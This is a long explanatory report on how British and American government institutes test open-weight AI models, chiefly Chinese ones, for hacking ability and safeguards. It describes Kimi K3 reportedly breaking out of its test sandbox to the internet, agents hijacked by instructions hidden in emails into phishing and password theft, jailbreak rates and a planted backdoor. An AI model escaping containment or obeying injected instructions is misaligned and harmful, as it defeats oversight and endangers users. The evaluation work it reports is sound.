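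In a hacking exercise, the solver is an agent, a model that repeatedly chooses a command, runs it and reads the output. The agent looks for a hidden string of text, called a flag, and the scorer only has to check whether the agent's answer contains it. The tester can allow several attempts and limit the agent's messages, time or spending. These settings affect the score, as the three attempts allowed in Moonshot's exploit test did.

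The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the tester's system. Sandboxes can fail. *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the open internet from a sandbox that the firm Frontier Security had built on UK AISI's software.

Because the parts of a task are separate, a tester can switch models by changing one name in a command, without changing the questions or the marking. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers and with weights stored on the tester's own machine. An institute can therefore give the same test to a closed model and an open-weight one, which it has to do to measure the gap in their performance.

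The parts can also serve purposes that UK AISI did not plan. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes Inspect tasks that check multiple-choice benchmarks for flaws. The solver passes the questions to the scorers without sending them to a model, and the scorers check for bad writing, questions that have leaked into training data, and shortcuts like the long answers that EleutherAI found in WMDP-Bio.

### EleutherAI's harness

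EleutherAI's own testing tool, the *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, is older than Inspect and has a narrower purpose. It runs more than 60 academic benchmarks and is especially useful to people who have a model's weights. They can load a partly trained checkpoint, such as Pythia at step 100,000, and run the same benchmark on it as on the finished model. They can also use the harness to alter a model's activations during a test.

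The preview of its next version has four built-in question formats: multiple choice, cloze, a free answer, and an answer after step-by-step reasoning. The cloze format suits models without chat training, like those in the filtering project, because it doesn't require the model to follow instructions. Closed services often don't provide the probabilities that this format relies on, so a tester may have to ask for a written answer instead.

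The two tools overlap, since the harness can query commercial services and Inspect can run ordinary question-and-answer tests. The main practical difference is that Inspect comes with agents, sandboxes and tools such as a command line and a web browser. The institutes need these to test whether a model can carry out an attack, whereas a builder checking a training run mostly needs scores on standard questions that take little time and computing power to produce.

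Results from different tools can be hard to compare even when the questions are the same. EleutherAI's unfiltered baseline scored noticeably higher on WMDP-Bio in multiple-choice form than in cloze form. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for recording results, with converters for both Inspect and the harness.

### Inspect Evals and the Engineering Playbook

Inspect is a framework, so the tests have to be written separately. Later in 2024, UK AISI launched Inspect Evals, a shared collection of ready-made tests, with the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, and Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and was then on UK AISI's technical staff, explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks in private, which duplicated work and left mistakes undiscovered. The collection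 has grown from dozens of tests to more than 200.

UK AISI has since handed over much of the upkeep. Allaire's company, Meridian Labs, now develops Inspect jointly with the institute. Arcadia Impact maintained Inspect Evals under contract to UK AISI, according to Jay, who was in charge of the collection's technology and standards. By November 2026 a London non-profit had taken over. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026) describes a stricter policy on contributions. Open-model builders, like everyone else, now need the maintainers' approval before they can add code or change a test. Without it, they can still use the software as freely as before, report faults, and add tests they host themselves to a public register.

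In June 2026 UK AISI added the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working methods behind its tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides these into five layers:

- Evaluate covers Inspect and the design of repeatable tests.
- Isolate covers sandboxes, with stricter containment for riskier work.
- Connect covers requests to outside model providers, including records of what researchers sent and what it cost.
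- Run covers the researcher's machine, data and computing power.
- Scale covers the use of supercomputers to run the largest open-weight models.

The last layer matters most for open models, because a public download is of little use to a university or a small country's institute that can't run a model with trillions of parameters. UK AISI suggests that organisations could use the whole guide as a plan for "building their own AISI".

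### Which open-model groups use the tools

More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. Allaire described the early contributors as including other safety institutes, leading AI companies and safety research organisations, without naming an open-model builder, and Hogarth's compliment to the open builders doesn't show that they helped to write it. The users whom UK AISI names, Apollo Research and METR, test models for dangerous behaviour. Apollo dropped its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect.

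There are two clear cases of adoption on the open side. In one, *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of scientific research agents that Ai2 built on Inspect. Institute researchers also study Ai2's models, but neither exchange required Ai2 and the institute, which supplies Inspect, to plan anything together.

Hugging Face's use of Inspect could affect more builders. In February 2026 the company launched Community Evals, a system for publishing test scores on its website, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). A benchmark's owner describes the test in a file whose format Hugging Face adapted from Inspect. Anyone can then submit a model's score, which appears on the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a score gets a "verified" badge only if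 the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect. A Chinese builder who wants the badge must therefore use software from a British government body, but doesn't need any contact with that body. The badge confirms how someone obtained the score and does not show whether the model is safe.

Hugging Face's earlier Open LLM Leaderboard ran on EleutherAI's harness. EleutherAI lists NVIDIA, Cohere, Nous Research and the BigScience and BigCode projects among the harness's other users, all of which have released open-weight models. Most of the open-model builders named as users of either tool therefore use the harness, which was made by another open-model builder, while the safety testers that UK AISI names use the institute's tool.

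CAISI has no comparable link with an open-model builder. Its research agreement of March 2026 is with OpenMined, which makes open-source software but doesn't build large models. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will study how to test AI when the model, the data or the questions must stay secret. OpenMined's program PySyft is meant to let organisations run computations together without sharing confidential material. This would help most with closed models, where both the company's weights and the official's test need protecting. With an open-weight model, CAISI can download the weights and run a secret test on its own computers.

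### UK AISI's table of safeguards

The shared research agenda began with the blog post that UK AISI published alongside the filtering study in August 2025. The post included a table of ways to reduce or monitor the risks of open-weight models, grouped by where each measure takes effect.

| Kind | Measures |
|---|---|
| Model-based: part of the weights | Training data curation; tamper-resistant fine-tuning; model provenance |
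| Scaffolding-based: separate software or labels | Watermarks and other marks on generated content; monitoring and content filters |
| Procedural: decisions about testing and release | Full-access audits; documentation; staged deployment; checks on customers; withdrawing and replacing models; withholding the weights of high-risk models |

A user can leave out the scaffolding, but UK AISI still sees some value in it. A content filter can prevent accidents and stop an unskilled user, and it saves work for a company that wants to build a safe product on the model.

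Of the two measures that the researchers rated near the top, data curation lowers the risk and a full-access audit measures the risk that remains. An audit can influence the decision to publish only if the institute gets the weights before release, and only the builder can supply them. The institute therefore has a reason to seek the builder's cooperation, but a builder who expects bad results has a reason to refuse.

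UK AISI also wrote an example checklist of questions that builders could voluntarily answer to summarise how they had managed a release's risks. Completed checklists would help outsiders compare releases if builders gave enough detail for someone to check their answers.

### Sixteen open problems

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) turns part of the table into a research agenda. It leaves out anything a user can easily disable, such as a content filter, and anything that isn't mainly a machine-learning problem, such as checks on customers. The 16 remaining problems fall into five stages of a model's life.

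| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | How well curation works for different harms; how to extend it to more languages, media and larger models; how abilities emerge from data |
| Training methods | How to make the removal of knowledge durable; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop it using harmful information that it looks up |
| Tampering tests | How to build standard tests; which changes to the weights to try; how to find the attacks that matter; how to test thousands of models |
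| Staged deployment | How to protect the hidden part of a divided model; how to make such a model fast; whether special hardware or encryption could help |
| Provenance | How to make watermarks last; how to trace models' ancestry; how to prove what happened in training |

Take the extension of filtering to larger datasets. EleutherAI's word search caught 98% of the relevant papers in its test. If N documents contain a fact and a filter catches a share r of them, the number left is:

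N × (1 − r)

With r at 98%, a filter leaves 20 of 1,000 documents, or 200 of 10,000. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn from fewer examples, need stricter filters. The poisoning study gives some reason for concern, since a fixed number of documents was enough to plant the backdoor at every model size tested, although learning to write gibberish is much simpler than learning biology. EleutherAI filtered only English text, and a multilingual model would need good filters for every language in its training data. Mistakes are also expensive, because a developer may not discover that a filter is poor until the end of a long training run.

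Among the training methods, the hardest problem is probably how to remove knowledge after training so that it stays removed. One approach simulates an attacker while the safeguard is still in training. In outline, the developer tries to make this quantity small:

L_good(θ) − L_bad(θ′)

Here θ is the model's weights, and θ′ is the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them for a few steps. L_good is the model's error on ordinary text, and L_bad is its error on the harmful subject. A low total means the model is still useful and the attack has failed to make it good at the harmful subject. But a real attacker can choose a different attack, and Casper and colleagues note that training for each of these methods has covered only a narrow class of attacks.

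They also report that safeguards often seem stronger in their inventors' own tests than when other researchers attack them. The size of the gap is hard to judge because researchers variously count tokens, steps, computing and effort. They list this lack of a common unit among the difficulties with tampering tests.

Another problem at that stage is deciding which attacks to run. A tester who wants to try five step sizes, four datasets, three methods of fine-tuning and four lengths of training has to run 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 attacks on a single model, before trying to prune the weights, merge the model with another or compress it. Testing only a few combinations is risky. In the attack by Rosati's group on EleutherAI's Strong Filter model, a tester who had tried only the smaller step size would have thought the model much safer. Researchers don't yet know which attacks are necessary and which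 are redundant, so a builder could choose, honestly or otherwise, the tests that its model passes.

Staged deployment is a possible compromise between builders and institutes. A builder could publish most of a model's layers and keep the others on its own server. Users would run the published layers on their own computers and send the output to the server to finish the calculation, so the builder could monitor use and cut off access. If no serious problem appeared, the builder could publish the remaining layers.

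However, users could record what goes into the hidden layers and what comes out, then train a replacement. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model, and nobody knows how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or of the hidden part. Speed is also a problem, because language models produce one token at a time and each token requires a trip to the server. If a trip took 50 milliseconds, communication alone would add 25 seconds to a 500-token answer. Users would also lose the privacy and independence that attract many of them to open weights, at least until the full release.

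Once a model is public, people modify it and upload the results under new names. Tracing a model's ancestry from its weights would help researchers see how widely a dangerous model had spread, and it might help a host such as Hugging Face find copies that break its rules. The simplest method compares every model with every other. For n models, the number of comparisons is:

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Comparing every pair among 2,000 models would require almost two million comparisons, and Hugging Face may receive thousands of new models in a day. Some models also have several parents, because people merge models by averaging their weights. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, can pass on abilities without copying any weights. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also alter the model.

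Proof of training would address a gap in Moonshot's account of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose training data nobody outside the company can inspect. In principle, a builder could use cryptography to prove that it had left out certain documents without revealing the rest. For now, this takes too much computing power to be practical for a training run with trillions of tokens and billions of parameters.

### Whose agenda it is

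Four of the 22 authors list UK AISI as an affiliation. Most of the others are at universities, including MIT, Stanford, Princeton and the Université de Montréal. The rest include researchers from the think tank Demos and two AI safety organisations, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI. Stephen Casper appears under MIT, although he had worked on the filtering project for UK AISI.

Hugging Face, represented by Avijit Ghosh, is the only company on the author list that hosts or builds open-weight models on any scale. No author represents DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, Meta, Ai2 or EleutherAI. Kyle O'Brien has experience from EleutherAI but is listed under a research fellowship, and Stella Biderman is thanked for discussing drafts. The agenda is therefore mainly the work of people who study open-weight models. Builders might have ranked the problems differently or added others, such as how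 to pay for safeguards that competitors leave out.

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations whose models had the most downloads on Hugging Face, chose the most popular model each had released that year, and searched its technical documents for the five kinds of safeguard. The documents for six models mentioned curating data for safety, in some cases only in a sentence or two or only for later stages of training. Only those for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tampering tests. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance, and the documents for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards. Builders may use safeguards without reporting them, so these counts measure disclosure rather than safety.

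According to the paper, companies have little incentive to do better. A technical safeguard for an open-weight model can only delay a determined attacker, so a builder may spend a lot on one and gain little. Some large developers also make outside testing harder, through technical obstacles or terms that could expose well-meaning researchers to legal action. Moonshot's account of K3.1 Pro a year later would count as a report on data curation, but it includes no tampering tests.

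## United States evaluations of Chinese open-weight models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published four assessments of Chinese open-weight models. The first covered three DeepSeek models, and the next three covered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in that order. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had directed CAISI to carry out and publish such assessments.

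### Testing without asking

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers and sent no queries to Z.ai's service. They tested DeepSeek's models in the same way. For tasks that need an agent, they used the standard agent in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software.

The Chinese companies contributed only what they had already published: recommended settings, a prompt for mathematics questions and their own test scores. CAISI used those scores to check its installation. If its copy of GLM-5.2 had scored lower than Z.ai reported on the same questions, the set-up would probably have been faulty, but the copy matched Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on a 2026 mathematics contest. Mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without the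 prompt. CAISI describes no other help from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, so there is no sign of collaboration in any of the four assessments.

American companies took a more active part, although their best models are closed. CAISI tested versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that the public can't get, with the surrounding filters switched off, to measure what the models could do. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described agreements that let the centre test American models before release. Z.ai, by contrast, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, before CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and NIST (2026) published the results on 17 July. The weights had by then been available for a month, so a bad result could only warn the people downloading them.

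### DeepSeek and the claim of dominance

In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results from 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking.

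The gap between the Chinese and American models was wider on security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

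Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking and jailbreak results partly support the warning, but a table of eight benchmarks that CAISI published that December suggests the performance claim is too strong. V3.1 beat Claude Opus 4 on three of them. It beat gpt-oss on six and lost on the two hacking tests. The comparison with gpt-oss would have mattered most to a company that wanted to run a model on its own machines, because gpt-oss was the only one of the four American models that anyone could download.

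NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". Its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. This shows that V3.1 wasn't the cheapest option at that level of performance, but not that American models were cheaper in general.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the language of the question

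Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, up from 36.7% for V3.1. Both models scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics contest (93.1% to 91.8%) but lower on the other seven benchmarks.

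CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

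In September CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It then enlarged the question set, so later scores aren't comparable with the September ones. The measure is also narrower than "censorship" suggests. It counts agreement with the party, so a model that avoided a subject altogether might get a low score.

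CAISI left censorship out of its assessments of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but an outside test suggests that censorship now varies among Chinese models. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models for Vals AI, a testing company. He varied the language and what the model knew about the user. Some Chinese models criticised their government quite readily. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

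CAISI also tracks the adoption of Chinese models, which is one of the Commerce Department's worries about them. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and under 5% as many as the American model gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1.

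### Turning benchmarks into months

In a May 2026 assessment, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI thought it was closer to GPT-5.

To combine many benchmarks into one score, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

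p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The odds of success, meaning the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing, take a simpler form:

p ÷ (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

CAISI uses a program to find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Solving half of a hard set of tasks counts for more than solving half of an easy set, so CAISI can compare models that weren't all tested on the same tasks.

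For its charts, CAISI stretches the ability scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A gap of 100 points therefore multiplies them by:

10^(100 ÷ 400) ≈ 1.78

If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model with 100 more points should solve it 64% of the time. V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI expresses a gap in months by looking for the time when American models were at about the Chinese model's level.

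The table gives the percentages behind these scores, along with those of GLM-5.2 from the July assessment.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
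| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

The results do not quite fit the formula's assumption that a model with more ability is better at every task. Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 points, about 200 more than V4 Pro, but V4 Pro did slightly better on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests. Some of those leads may be luck, but most of the gap between the two models still comes from hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the table, should have had about as much influence as the three mathematics contests together. An analyst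 who gave most weight to science and mathematics would have found almost no lag.

GLM-5.2 seemed to narrow the gap. CAISI put its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI separately estimated the hacking gap at four to seven months. But GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks used to test both. The exception is CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 Pro's score is an estimate from part of the test.

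Between the two assessments, CAISI also dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench, in which a model builds attacks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Some of the apparent progress from eight months to six probably comes from these changes. The margins of error on CAISI's scores don't account for this effect, because they are calculated for a fixed set of benchmarks.

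### Which model to compare on cost

In its V4 Pro assessment, CAISI explained how it chose an American model for the cost comparison. It excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI listed this result among its main findings, although it contradicted the department's message from the previous September.

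The rule for choosing the American model excludes models with a high price per token before anyone has measured what they cost to use. Such a model can still be cheap if it needs few tokens. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money spent on failed attempts.

Which model is cheaper also depends on the kind of work. At the prices CAISI used, a task with 100,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output would cost about 24 cents with V4 Pro and about 17 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Both companies charge much less for input that the service has processed recently. If all the input qualified for that lower price, the task would cost about 7 cents with V4 Pro and about 10 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent sends its growing record of the task back to the model at every step, so much of its input qualifies.

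These are all the developers' own prices. Anyone may host an open-weight model and charge less, and users with suitable hardware can run it themselves without paying a per-token fee.

### GLM-5.2's uneven safeguards

CAISI had not reported any safeguard tests for V4 Pro, but it ran several on GLM-5.2. One test used 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

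GLM-5.2 behaved differently when a task had no malicious framing. CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks with up to 300 turns each, and it never refused to continue building the attack. An attacker can therefore avoid a refusal by not mentioning their purpose. Preventing this is hard because someone testing their own software may give the model the same task. In the separate capability test, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

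GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but many more than the American ones. CAISI also tried to hijack it with 31 publicly known attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. CAISI then used a program to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. Not every later Chinese model, then, did as poorly as DeepSeek did in 2025.

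CAISI tested Claude and GPT-5.5 with their makers' filters running, and GLM-5.2 without an added filter. This matches how people would use each model if they hosted GLM-5.2 themselves. But some of the American models' advantage therefore comes from software around the model, which an American open-weight model would also lack. Z.ai's own service may also have filters that CAISI did not test.

The larger limitation is that CAISI tested the safeguards only with prompts, not with fine-tuning or abliteration (altering the weights to remove refusals). CAISI acknowledges this and calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The refusal rates therefore mainly show how well the safeguards stop casual users.

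### Private tests and CAISI's answers

PortBench, the hijacking test and both sets of safeguard questions are private, so neither Z.ai nor independent researchers can check whether a question was unfair or a correct answer was marked wrong. Such mistakes occur even in respected benchmarks. EleutherAI could find and fix the flaws in WMDP-Bio only because the questions were public.

CAISI keeps tests private because models may be trained on public ones. If a benchmark's answers are on the web, a model may score well by recalling them. That could explain why DeepSeek's model looked better on the benchmarks the company chose to report. DeepSeek may also have worked harder on the skills those benchmarks measure, and the scores fit either explanation.

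Some of the evidence for a real gap comes from tests other than CAISI's secret ones. V4 Pro was far behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive, which is public, and on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from the independent ARC Prize Foundation, although the ARC-AGI-2 questions CAISI used are not public. In May CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but by July it was still describing the test in a short paragraph. An account with a few sample tasks would help outsiders judge the test.

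CAISI also says that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good answer to the suspicion that it looked for tests DeepSeek would fail. Its chart comparing the two sides' evidence is less careful, because the CAISI half shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro was behind. The benchmarks on which it kept up are in the full table.

CAISI gave all models the same agent software and token limits, and used the settings that the developers recommended. Equal limits allow a clean comparison, but they don't account for differences in token prices. A user might let a model with cheaper tokens work for much longer on the same budget. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token limits.

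### GLM-5.3 and the pause in publication

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while it carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website in May. In a June letter about the reported pause, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compared with American ones.

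Reports on Chinese models kept appearing. The GLM-5.2 assessment and NIST's account of the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 came out in July, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 followed on 17 September. The pause therefore seems to have affected mainly American models, which appear in these publications only for comparison. Each assessment may be sound, but together they leave the public knowing much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

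Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August with a warning about its hacking ability. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). About three weeks after the weights were released, CAISI published its assessment, calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Anthropic also tested the safeguards in simulated attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques all failed on Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent repeat of that comparison would be useful.

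The political use of CAISI's results has since changed. In 2025 Lutnick argued that Americans should avoid Chinese models because they were weak. In November 2026 a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cited the GLM-5.3 finding to argue that such models were dangerously strong. The committees wrote that people could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. They cited a five-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview, and CAISI had already estimated in July that the gap in hacking was about four months.

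In early December, GLM-5.3 was still the most recent Chinese model on NIST's list of the centre's assessments. The list did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Moonshot had released its weights a month earlier.

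## The UK measurement of the cyber gap and the joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI also tests open-weight models for hacking ability and reports how many months they lag behind the best closed models. It published its first estimate in July 2026, finding that the two leading open-weight models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

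### Seventy tasks and a simulated company

The estimate is based on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what compiled code does, breaking into a website or defeating weak encryption. UK AISI sorts these tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them.

| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
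|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

A model gets five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI's full set has 96 tasks, but the institute used these 70 so it could compare new models with older ones. It also ran all 96 with 20 times as many tokens, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones, so a tight token limit probably didn't produce the result.

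The other test is "The Last Ones", a cyber range that imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The model begins with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps. According to TechInformed, it has to survey the network and attack a web application, then steal passwords, move from machine to machine, tamper with the system that builds the company's software and finally copy out the company's data. UK AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model has ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its main score is the average number of steps it completes.

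### Reading off a lag

To turn scores into months, UK AISI finds the closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and compares their release dates:

lag = release date of open-weight model − release date of matching closed model

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, a gap of 4.3 months according to *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The other comparisons also measure the time between the release dates of matched models.

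| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

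The last row doesn't fit the headline figure of 4 to 7 months. V4-Pro did worse on the range than a closed model that was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking. The figure is a fair summary of GLM-5.2's results, but it covers V4-Pro only on the narrow tasks. Even there the fit is loose, since Clark places V4-Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. If V4-Pro only matched GPT-5, the lag would be about eight months.

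The method can't measure small differences in lag, because strong closed models come out only every few months. If GLM-5.2 had done slightly worse on the narrow tasks, its nearest match might have been Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6, and its lag would have jumped from four months to nearly seven. The expert level, which matters most, also has only eight tasks, so the finding that GLM-5.2 kept up at every level is least certain there.

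UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges than tasks, and because the score doesn't show why a model got stuck partway through a range. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have been unable to keep following a long plan. The steps mostly come in sequence, so a model stuck at step 11 gets no credit for later steps it could have completed. Clark takes the longer lag on the range as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than closed ones. That may be right, but evidence from two models is limited.

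The claim that the gap has narrowed is plausible but not well established. The ranges for the two years overlap, the newer one is based on two models, and outsiders can't check the older one because UK AISI hasn't published the tests behind it. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was comparable to that of Opus 4.6, which gives the claim some support.

There can also be a large difference in ability even when the lag is short. In April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February, but the April models were well ahead of it. UK AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

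### Price and effort

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. UK AISI also compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. The institute ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have been different.

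These prices matter because UK AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, while an attacker is more likely to have a fixed budget. One Opus run costs as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs. Some of those extra runs might get further if V4-Pro fails partly through bad luck, but they would be wasted if it can't do a particular step. The cost per task is weak evidence of whether extra runs would help, because it covers only tasks that both models could solve reliably.

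UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. An attacker could write better prompts, build a more suitable agent or fine-tune the weights. Nobody knows how much this would add for GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking by training it on security challenges, and this achieved very little. That result supports UK AISI's view that the underestimate is small, but gpt-oss was a much weaker model.

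### Kimi K3's results

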